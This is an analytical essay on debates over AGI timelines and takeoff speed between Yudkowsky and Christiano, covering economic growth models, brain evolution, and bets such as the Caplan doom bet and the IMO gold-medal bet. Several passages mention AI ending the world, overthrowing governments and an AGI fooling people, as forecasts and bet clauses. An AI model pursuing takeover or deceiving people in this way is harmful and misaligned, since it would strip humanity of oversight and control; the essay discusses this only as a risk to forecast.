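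Yudkowsky also believed that a small change in a system can make a very large difference to what it does. His example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 in the next generation, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level after ten thousand generations, whereas with an average of 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. He expected AI to cross a similar threshold once it was good enough at improving itself.

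Christiano agreed that AI would eventually improve itself very quickly, but he expected to see slower versions first. He thought an AI that could transform itself in a month should appear years before one that could do it in a day. Another commenter suggested a simple model that fits both ideas. In it, people improve AI at a constant rate *H*, and AI adds improvements in proportion to its own quality *A*, so total progress is *H* + *RA* per year. Progress is nearly linear at first and becomes exponential later. But when AI contributes as much as people do, progress is only twice as fast as with people alone. Christiano thought this was the right kind of model, though his own were more complicated, and he asked Yudkowsky why AI should jump from far slower than people to far faster.

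Even if both men had accepted this model, they would have struggled to get a date from it. If *A* starts at zero, AI catches up with people after about 14 years when *R* is 5% a year and after about 35 years when *R* is 2%. After two years, progress is 5% above a straight line in the first case and 2% above it in the second. Nobody could measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

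Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how many new ideas AGI needed. Christiano didn't think GPT-3 lacked any essential ingredient of general intelligence, and he expected its successors to reach human level gradually. Yudkowsky thought AGI would take at least one more big insight, "maybe 2-4 big ones". His example of a big insight was the discovery, around 2006, of how to train networks with many layers, and he knew of nothing as important since.

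This estimate fits poorly with a median well before 2050. If insights of that size arrive at random, once every fifteen years on average, then counting from 2021, the median date for the next one is about 2032. The median is 2047 for the second, 2062 for the third and 2077 for the fourth. Yudkowsky could still have held an early median if he thought that one insight would probably be enough, or that the much larger field of 2021 would find them faster, but he didn't give a rate. Christiano doubted that the insight about deep networks was a single event, since it had come from many smaller improvements in different places.

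Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea did more good than spending four times as much on computation, and more surprised as the field grew. They then looked at transformers, the network design behind the GPT models. The 2017 paper that introduced them seemed to show that they needed about 100 times less computation for English–German translation and 10 times less for English–French. Christiano hadn't expected such a large gain and counted it as evidence against his view. Magic's unusually cheap 2026 model may be a more recent example. It counts for less if the leading companies were already using similar methods, because Christiano meant gains over the best existing work.

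### Will world output double in four years before it doubles in one?

Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it doubled in any single year, which gave the two sides a definite event to argue over. The economy was growing by 3% or 4% a year, a rate that doubles it in about twenty years. If growth rises to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% in four successive years, output more than doubles over that period and Christiano is right. He is wrong if growth stays near 4% until an AGI suddenly takes over and transforms the planet.

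Yudkowsky expected the second outcome. He thought growth would stay at about 5% a year, and that everyone would then die within seconds. He argued that world output is the sum of so many activities that bottlenecks in some usually hold up a large improvement in another. Many of those bottlenecks are legal. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer, and an AI that could build houses cheaply would still need planning permission. He thought AI would have a large effect on output only once it could get around these obstacles and start its own economy.

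Christiano replied that explosive growth would start with chips, data centres, solar panels, robots and the factories that make them, rather than with houses or medicine. He thought it unlikely that every country would block the industries where it started. Cotra added that Google was already using machine learning to manage the load on its own chips, which no regulator had prevented.

Regulation makes the test harder to interpret. If AI improves as gradually as Christiano expected but governments keep most of it out of use, economic output may never double in four years before the world ends. Yudkowsky's forecast about output would then be correct even though the technology had developed as Christiano expected. Christiano recognised this. He also said the main thing he learned on the first evening was that Yudkowsky didn't expect a surprise AI product to make much money, even if one could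 end the world.

The test is only loosely connected to the date of AGI. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. That is true if the date of superintelligence is fixed, because a slow takeoff has to begin earlier to reach the same point. Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. For example, one person might expect the economy to speed up from 2035 and superintelligence to arrive in 2045, while another expects nothing unusual until superintelligence arrives in 2033. The first person expects a slower takeoff, but still expects the effects of AI to come two years later than the second does.

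The test does matter for very early dates. If output has to double over four years first, an ordinary economy is good evidence that the final stage is at least a few years away. Yudkowsky asked whether it would make a difference if everything went wrong in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if that meant AI remaking the solar system in 2025, his prediction would have been wrong. Yudkowsky thought an ordinary economy was almost no evidence either way, so he could take 2024 seriously. Beyond the next few years, this disagreement does little to separate their dates, because a median of 2035 or 2045 is compatible with either view.

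### Software, hardware and brains

Yudkowsky and Christiano briefly discussed how much sooner AGI would arrive with more hardware, which bears more directly on dates than anything they said about world output. Yudkowsky said that twice as much hardware might bring AGI only about three months closer, because he thought software progress mattered much more. Christiano guessed about a year.

Someone who believed Yudkowsky's figure for software progress should have expected AGI much sooner than someone who believed Christiano's. In the simplified calculation for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, software that halves the computation needed every three months gives a date of about 2025, ten years earlier than a yearly halving does. Yudkowsky wouldn't have accepted the anchor, and he expected software to matter most just before AGI, so 2025 wasn't his forecast.

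Later measurements showed the computation needed halving about every eight months, which is between the two estimates and somewhat closer to Christiano's year. But Christiano also predicted that the halving would take noticeably longer than a year for most tasks and for an AI capable of improving itself, and he seems to have overestimated that time.

Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much his confidence in software depended on his view of human evolution. If people are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because their brains are bigger, then adding computation to a reasonably good design may be enough to reach human intelligence. If the main difference is better algorithms, adding more computation may help little until somebody finds them.

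Yudkowsky argued that brain size alone couldn't have produced human intelligence. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as a human's, and large dinosaurs could have grown bigger brains using a smaller share of their bodies' resources than early humans needed. If more brain reliably produced more intelligence, some large animal should have become intelligent this way long before humans did. He concluded that our ancestors already had better algorithms, which made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also expected to find many genetic changes in brain circuitry from the period when human brains were growing, and noted that the prefrontal cortex had expanded twice as fast as the rest.

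Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size, or the number of neurons. Elephants need large brains to run large bodies, and he and Cotra thought elephants had far fewer synapses than people. Birds are clever with very small brains, so clearly not every animal has evolved the best brain it could support. Chimpanzees are also exceptionally clever for animals, which suggested to him that they already had whatever makes humans special. As a check, he extended the relationship between brain size and intelligence among people down to the size of a chimpanzee's brain. This predicted a person with an IQ of about 40, which seemed to him roughly right. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was unfair, because people with an IQ of 40 usually have damaged brains, not just small ones.

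Shulman questioned whether greater intelligence would have helped elephants much. Among people, he said, intelligence correlates with job performance at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but only about 0.2 for simple manual work. An animal without hands has even fewer ways to use intelligence. If the correlation for elephants or orcas is 0.1 or 0.05, evolution would have selected for intelligence much less strongly. This considerably weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because it explains why elephants didn't become highly intelligent without relying on any claim about their algorithms.

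Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had argued that brain algorithms had improved since the dinosaurs, but not that they had changed greatly since humans and chimpanzees split. Yudkowsky agreed that his view didn't require such a change, and thought that about 95% of the important differences from dinosaurs should already have been present in the human-chimpanzee common ancestor. Christiano was willing to include in "size" the small algorithmic changes that usually come with a larger brain.

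On Christiano's account, the brain is a reasonable guide to how much computation AGI needs, which supports Cotra's approach. His account also suggests that AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level fairly quickly. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and under Cotra's rule for training data, a network three times as large needs about seven times as much computation to train. At the rates in the simplified calculation, that increase takes less than four years. But this doesn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knew when AI would reach chimpanzee level.

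Yudkowsky thought the brain was weaker evidence about the minimum computing power needed. He found it entirely plausible that a human-level mind could run on Moravec's 10¹³ operations a second, a thousandth of what Cotra allowed for, if its algorithms were as sophisticated as the brain's. The hardware would then already have been good enough in 2021, and the date would depend on when somebody found the algorithms. The history of elephants and dinosaurs can't help predict when that would happen, because evolution doesn't produce algorithms the way researchers do.

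### Few near-term disagreements

Christiano repeatedly offered to make predictions on any topic Yudkowsky chose. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people with Christiano's views, but named few events that would show who was right. He argued that if they agreed about everything that would happen before the end, neither could claim the better track record.

Yudkowsky mostly expected to make the same short-term forecasts as Christiano. If a benchmark had two years of steady results, he too would usually expect the trend to continue. He thought some trends would suddenly break upwards, but he couldn't say which, so he would have preferred to bet on a large collection of them. They never agreed on how to choose the trends or what would count as a break, but they did eventually make a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

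Events that would favour Christiano's view were easier to name than events that would favour Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said that a company spending more than $50 billion on one AGI project would be slight evidence for Christiano's view, and that spending $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence. A factory on the way to building copies of itself would also favour Christiano. Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions were about the last months before AGI killed everyone, when there would be little time left to learn from them.

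The Riemann hypothesis was a partial exception. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought an early proof would fit his view better, because he thought AI could make such advances while the economy barely changed. But he gave only about a 65% chance that a proof would come before the end at all if timelines were relatively long, and 40% if the end came within five years. The proof therefore slightly favours his view of how AI would affect the economy, but he hadn't predicted when it would come.

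For the same reason, the debates are weak evidence about dates. Two people could agree about every benchmark through 2026 and still have median AGI dates of 2030 and 2045, if one of them expected a single missing insight to turn up soon. Neither steady progress nor a sudden jump before then would show which of them was right, unless the jump was AGI itself. In the transcripts, Yudkowsky explains in detail how he thought AGI would arrive, but his median could still have been anywhere from the late 2020s to the late 2030s.

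## What did they bet, and what do the bets show?

None of Yudkowsky's known bets was on the date of AGI. He bet Caplan that AI would end the world before 2030, and he beat Christiano in a bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at a mathematics contest by 2025. The Caplan bet is weak evidence of what he believed, because he made it half as a joke and on terms close to an ordinary loan. The mathematics bet shows that AI moved faster in one field than Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky himself had put the chance of a gold medal at only "at least 16%".

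### The bet with Caplan

Caplan paid Yudkowsky the $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky or his heirs owe $200 in 2017 dollars if the world survives until 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended, so he received the money in advance. Under the terms Caplan published, Caplan wins even if everyone only seems to be alive because an AGI is fooling them.

Without interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. But he also gets to use the money for thirteen years. If *r* is the yearly interest rate after inflation, $100 grows to $100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ by 2030. He breaks even when this amount equals $200 times the chance that the world survives, so the break-even chance of doom is 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

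| Real interest rate | Value of $100 after 13 years | Break-even chance of doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | About 0% |

Caplan saw this too, and called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

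The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan. It differs little, because a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at a real rate of 2%, he would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so the loan would have been better for him however likely he thought doom was. The percentages in the table show when the bet is better than doing nothing, which is an easier test than being better than a loan.

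Yudkowsky explained why he made the bet in the same comments, on the day Caplan announced it. Caplan had won every bet he had made, while Yudkowsky had just lost two large ones, including one on AlphaGo. So Yudkowsky asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, hoping to exploit his winning streak. He stressed that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". But he allowed that people might read something into his choice of 2030, since his gut feeling had been that he couldn't reasonably ask for the world to survive longer than that.

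That makes it hard to infer a probability from the bet. The break-even calculation assumes that both people want to make money, and Yudkowsky was paying for a joke, or at most for a very odd kind of insurance. His remark about 2030 is more informative than the odds, because it suggests that in 2017 he considered AGI by 2030 a serious possibility. That fits the planning horizon of 2024 to 2056 he had given the year before.

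Scott Alexander later took the odds more literally. In an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that February, he read the bet as 50-50 odds on 2030, though he noted that Yudkowsky wasn't entirely serious. The bet implies even odds only if interest is zero.

A commenter on Caplan's post reported an older bet with Yudkowsky. They said they had paid him $10 in 2008, and in return he would owe them $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for Yudkowsky if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1%. The bet has no deadline, so he could have made it whether he expected superintelligence in 2020 or in 2200.

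Nobody else tried to make the 2017 bet with Caplan for nine years. Then Greg Colbourn, who also fears extinction from AI, accepted the same terms for larger sums (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500 in 2030 if the world is still here. Interest matters much less in this bet because it runs for less than four years. At a real rate of 2%, Colbourn needs about a 46% chance of doom to break even, compared with 35% for Yudkowsky. Colbourn's bet therefore implies a higher chance of doom by 2030, but he isn't part of MIRI, and he made the bet after several years of fast progress in AI.

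### Why the end of the world is hard to bet on

Caplan thinks people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing this. This is a fair challenge to somebody who is nearly certain of the date, but a weaker one to somebody who gives doom by 2030 a 40% chance, because they would have to live with the debts in the other 60% of cases. Caplan also assumes that they want to spend the money on themselves. A researcher trying to prevent the disaster might want more money now, but would need to stay solvent and employable in case the work took longer than expected.

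Caplan, the optimist, instead has to trust that Yudkowsky will have kept $200 for him, though Yudkowsky may not expect to live to 2030. One commenter on Caplan's post pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how seriously he took his own forecast. Another thought the result would depend mostly on whether both men remembered the bet and bothered to settle it.

For public figures, reputation is probably worth more than $100, and prepayment can't balance the reputational stakes. Yudkowsky will lose publicly if people are still around in 2030, but he can't gain reputation by winning, because nobody would be left to acknowledge that he was right.

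Prediction markets make this worse when they pay only after the event. Yudkowsky traded on Manifold at prices of up to 40% on AI wiping out humanity by 2030, but nobody holding "yes" could have collected if that happened. Anyone who only wanted to win play money would have bet on "no", whatever they believed. His trades probably expressed a real worry, but the price is a poor measure of how worried he was.

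People usually get around these problems by betting on an earlier event, one that should happen while money and reputations still matter. Both sides then have to agree on which event to use.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on only one topic from their long debate, AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In November 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was far too low and said his own probability was at least 16%.

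Christiano had competed in the Olympiad himself, and his first reaction was that 2025 was out of the question. He then looked through old papers and medal thresholds and found that gold was easier than he remembered. In February 2022 he wrote up his final figures in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem at one of them. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. If problem 6 was geometry, or if it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), problem 3 would count as the hardest.

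Yudkowsky and Christiano bet bits of epistemic credit rather than money. One bit doubles the weight that one forecaster deserves relative to the other. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because his probability was twice Christiano's. If it didn't, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. An observer who had trusted the two equally would move to 67% against 33% in Yudkowsky's favour after a gold medal, but only to 52% against 48% in Christiano's favour without one.

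The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely. Christiano would have liked Yudkowsky to commit to a higher number, since "at least 16%" let Yudkowsky look more confident afterwards than he had been. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have stood to gain 1.9 bits or lose 0.4. Christiano emailed him and then treated the figure as exactly 16%.

One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much for a question neither man had spent more than a few hours on, and suggested an increase of about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. The formula is right for two forecasters whose numbers reflect everything they believe, but these were quick guesses about one contest. Christiano also thought the bet tested little beyond his own intuition about a field he had never worked in. AI's Olympiad results showed almost no trend to extend, and few people had been working on theorem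 proving, so a sudden jump there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

### How the bet came out

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems, which put them near the top of the silver range. According to *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), they solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 but needed up to three days for some of them, far beyond the contest's time limit. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year instead of problem 6, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems didn't solve problem 3.

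A year later, models from OpenAI and Google each reached gold, scoring 35 out of 42 by solving the first five problems, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Both were general language models that worked in ordinary English within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

The result surprised most people who had been following the question. On 12 July 2025, the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave AI a 45% chance of winning gold by the end of the year. The probability rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement a week later, and the market resolved to "yes" once Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

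Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem and the hardest by Christiano's rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. He gained nothing from this because Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for the hardest problem. If Yudkowsky had said 10%, Christiano would have gained about a tenth of a bit, which would have offset very little of his loss.

In a long comment on the Manifold market, written before the 2025 contest and evidently by Christiano, he explained that he had thought AI was most likely to win with a specialised theorem prover, in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. He had also thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. The first expectation resembles what DeepMind did in 2024, and the second still held at the 2025 contest. But he also wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous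 four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so his 8% wasn't simply a misjudgement of how hard the contest was.

The medal was a noisy test. The gold threshold in 2025 was exactly 35, so one lost point would have meant silver. Problem 3 was also unusually easy. More than 15% of contestants solved it, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that AI could solve easy and medium problems at this level before the contest, and that missing the one "brutal" problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

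Over four years, though, the change was very large. The median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. Yudkowsky's 16% was closer to what happened than Christiano's 8% or the forecasters' median, but he still expected no gold medal by 2025.

### What Christiano said he would change

Before the result, Christiano wrote that losing the bet to an early gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he thought an early gold medal was about twice as likely if transformative AI comes by 2040 than if it doesn't. This is the only published link between the bet and a date for advanced AI. Yudkowsky seems never to have said how a gold medal would change his own timeline.

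Christiano had added that he would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem. That is what happened, so by his own rule his new probability for 2040 should have been between 25% and 40%.

He has since given much higher odds of powerful AI arriving soon. In November 2026, by which time he had joined OpenAI's board, he told Dwarkesh Patel there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down, according to Patel's notes to the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*. The same week, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the headline estimate to him. In 2022, Christiano had given a less demanding event a 25% chance over eighteen years. The Olympiad can explain only a small part of the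 increase, since he had expected even a clear loss to do no more than double the odds. AI progress after July 2025 probably explains most of the rest.

### The bets that nobody made

Yudkowsky complained in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the Olympiad was only what remained after he had offered several other subjects. He had named three things that he thought were likelier if Christiano was right about AI than if he himself was:

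- world output doubling in some four-year period before the world ends;
- somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model;
- ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year.

Christiano didn't expect the second before people had already faced the danger from AI, and he never expected many programmers to earn that much. He was willing to bet on growth, and discussed a bet on whether the economy would grow by at least 10% a year for four years before 2045. But he couldn't find a fair way for Yudkowsky to win. Yudkowsky expected an ordinary economy until everyone died, so he would be proved right only at the end. Christiano suggested paying him once there no longer seemed to be time for four years of such growth, for instance if output rose by 50% in one year after rising by less than 10% the year before. He admitted this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would get his money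 just before it became useless. He also offered to bet on milder events, such as training runs costing $1 billion, but they didn't agree on any of these bets.

Karnofsky later did make a bet about output, though with Caplan. Under the terms Caplan published in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky expects to break even if he gives the two outcomes a combined one-in-six chance. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year for twenty years to quadruple.

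This works because Karnofsky expects years of upheaval that people survive. It would not test Yudkowsky's view. If output grows by 5% a year until everyone dies, it will still be less than three times its 2024 level at that point, and the death of either bettor cancels the payment anyway.

### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against anyone who thought AI was about to become extremely dangerous. They were answering a forum post that gave this a chance of more than 30% within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

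- scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge;
- a training run of more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware worth $1 billion;
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems;
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS;
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, judged by Christiano's criteria;
- a robot that can load and empty a dishwasher at roughly human speed without breaking anything;
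- a self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They bet that no more than one of these would happen. Anyone who disagreed could bet against them at even odds with a deadline of the start of 2026, or at three to one in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of the start of 2030. To expect a profit, a taker had to put the probability of two or more happening above 50% by the first date or above 75% by the second.

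Two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Neither seems to have worked at MIRI.

This is weak evidence of what MIRI's staff believed. Several commenters pointed out that a person could see a 30% chance of dangerous AI by 2029 and still reasonably refuse a bet that required a 75% chance to break even. The original poster added that an AI could become extremely good at writing software, and so at improving itself, while still being bad at driving and washing dishes, because those need a detailed understanding of video and movement. Barnett found it baffling that anyone could expect AGI soon without expecting such things first. For someone who does, the bet depends partly on progress in robotics. A winner would also have tied up $1,500 for almost eight years to make $500, a return of less than 4% a year.

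Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu did so that December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett decided that most of the milestones were easier than he had thought. When he finally read through the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% of them needed only routine calculation.

But he didn't conclude that AGI was close, even after conceding the bet on short timelines years early. His median for AI that radically transforms human life was still 2047, close to Cotra's original median, though his single most likely year was about 2034. His own earlier median had been about 2070. He expected regulation, war or other delays to hold up the effects of very capable software.

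### A bet on the date itself

| Bet or offer | What decides it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and a commenter, 2008 | Whether the world survives unaligned superintelligence | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | Whether AI ends the world before 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | Whether AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky won |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Whether two of seven milestones happen in time | Both conceded |
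| Karnofsky and Caplan | Whether world output quadruples or halves by 2044 | Open |

Caplan's method would have worked for AGI too. In late 2022, someone who shared Cotra's original 2020 forecast could have paid Yudkowsky $100 in exchange for a promise to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2037. If Bensinger was right that Yudkowsky's probability for about that date was above 50%, Yudkowsky would have expected to pay back less than $100 on average. Cotra's forecast put the chance of transformative AI by then at roughly 20%, so the other person would have expected to get back about $160 on average. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 in a bank would have grown to only about $135.

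Both sides would have expected to profit, and the payment would have been due only if AGI hadn't arrived, when money should still be useful. They would have needed a definition of AGI and someone to judge whether it had been met. That is difficult, but no stranger than the clauses Yudkowsky wrote for his bet with Caplan. Neither side seems to have proposed such a bet.

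## How firm did they say their expectations were?

Yudkowsky was almost certain that AGI would come, and he thought the median estimate should be earlier than 2050, but he wouldn't name a year. He believed that people can rarely predict when an invention will arrive until it is about two years away, and often not even then. He was right that choosing a later median isn't automatically humbler. But that doesn't explain why he gave no weight to other informed forecasters, and some of his reasons for silence only justified keeping a number private. Most of MIRI's known decisions from 2020 to 2022 would have made sense for a wide range of AGI arrival dates.

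### Three levels of confidence

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky treated the eventual arrival of AGI as one of the few predictable facts about the future. He reasoned that researchers keep trying to build it and keep making progress, if slowly, and that human brains prove the problem has a solution. He thought AGI's arrival was the outcome to bet on, though he didn't call it a logical necessity.

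He was less sure that Cotra's date was too late. He based that conclusion on a model he mostly kept private, and he said he had credible intervals around his "unspoken median" and could be wrong in either direction. He claimed to know nothing useful about the particular year, and in 2016 he had added that nobody else had good knowledge of it either.

Soares seems to have agreed with much of this. A colleague reported in 2019 that Soares explained his view of timelines with the same arguments Yudkowsky used. But in 2021 Soares gave Carlsmith a figure of 85% by 2070, so he evidently didn't think those arguments ruled out giving a probability, at least over fifty years.

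### Why Yudkowsky wouldn't name a year

Yudkowsky called naming particular years "cognitively harmful". He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. For example, someone with a vague sense that AGI is fairly near might write down 2035 because it sounds reasonable, then plan around it as if they had calculated it. But Yudkowsky did give numbers on other hard questions, such as when AI would win Olympiad gold or prove the Riemann hypothesis. He didn't explain why putting numbers on his intuitions would do more harm for AGI than for mathematics.

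He also worried about other people, because in his experience AGI timelines were "not great for one's mental health" and others seemed to cope with them less well than he did. That is a reason to keep a date private, but secrecy has drawbacks too. In 2019 a LessWrong user described years of hushed, worried talk about timelines among people working on AI risk, many of whom advised against sharing the details. The user suspected that a number of them were frightened mainly because their leaders seemed frightened, and compared this to getting off a train at an unfamiliar station, where everyone follows the first few passengers, who are only guessing at the way out. If that was right, the fear spread even though dates were kept private, and the secrecy kept people from checking the reasoning.

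Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that timing is too hard, and he had made that case at length four years earlier.

### The fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students answered a questionnaire as smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

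Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but people leave when the alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it too. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI. People would be able to dispute every sign, just as they could say after AlphaGo that Go was easier than it had looked.

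He also didn't expect experts to give a clear warning. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting net energy from atoms as "moonshine". Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

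Yudkowsky chose these cases in hindsight, so they can't show how often experts make such mistakes. Fermi's forecast isn't clearly a mistake, because someone who is right to be 90% confident will still be wrong one time in ten. But Yudkowsky's argument didn't require experts to be wrong most of the time. He pointed out that people had also said flight was decades away when it really was. If experts are as likely to say "fifty years" two years before an invention as fifty years before it, hearing them say so shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The cases are therefore a reason to doubt confident predictions of a late date, but not a reason to expect an early one.

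He added that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Three months before his reactor worked, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away, because he could see how to build the reactor. Physicists outside the project probably still thought nuclear energy was far off even while the reactor was running.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said a robot wouldn't be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said AI wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to.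 The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%.

A few months later, an unexpected breakthrough on Winograd schemas fell short of 80%. Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from a real model of progress, since such a model should have made two-year predictions easy. His point is fair, but the two predictions were better than he made them sound. The Winograd prediction still held when he wrote, and the dishwasher one was quite safe. Five years later, Barnett and Besiroglu listed a similar task among milestones they mostly didn't expect by 2026.

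His evidence from surveys is stronger. In 2017, Grace and colleagues reported forecasts from 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked a nearly identical question about every task, and their combined forecast gave 44 years. A commenter on the essay suggested that the gap arose partly because the researchers asked about occupations had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, and may have felt that the last date had to be later than all the others. Even so, a forecast that moves by 77 years because of the questions around it doesn't reflect much knowledge about timing.

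Yudkowsky concluded that people can rarely predict the timing of big developments with confidence "beyond a one- or two-year horizon". MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* shared his closing lines with supporters, in which he warned that people who wait for certainty will usually not act until "after it's essentially over".

The essay also makes some predictions about the years before AGI, which have a mixed record. Yudkowsky thought that some scientists would accept that AGI was near only when an AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", by which time it would already be AGI. After ChatGPT's release, a commenter noted that it seemed to fit that description. AIs turned out to converse well years before AGI. He also expected it to become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away only "very soon before the end". By 2026 many people were saying so openly, but they still disagreed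 about the date by a decade or more, as he had predicted.

### Is a later median a humbler one?

In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argues with an invented character called Humbali, who keeps telling him to be less confident. Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy hadn't argued this way, but that he had recently met someone in the effective altruism movement who seemed almost offended that he wasn't moving his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's.

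Humbali points out that someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each of the next few years than Open Philanthropy does. This makes their distribution more concentrated, which means it has lower entropy. Humbali argues that anyone who admits they might be wrong should therefore spread their probability over more years, and that this will move their median later.

Yudkowsky replies with an example that has a much later median. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess that it will take another 50,000. This distribution is far more spread out than Open Philanthropy's. But if the chance of AGI is the same every year and reaches 50% after 50,000 years, the chance in the first 1,000 years is 1 − 0.5^(1,000/50,000), or about 1.4%. Even Humbali thinks it is overconfident to be almost 99% sure that there will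 be no AGI for a thousand years.

Humbali then says that a median thirty years away is about as uncertain as anyone can be, because a later one would mean claiming that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and an earlier one that it probably will. But the same reasoning works for any number of years. Someone who has no idea whether AGI will arrive within ten years should have a median ten years away.

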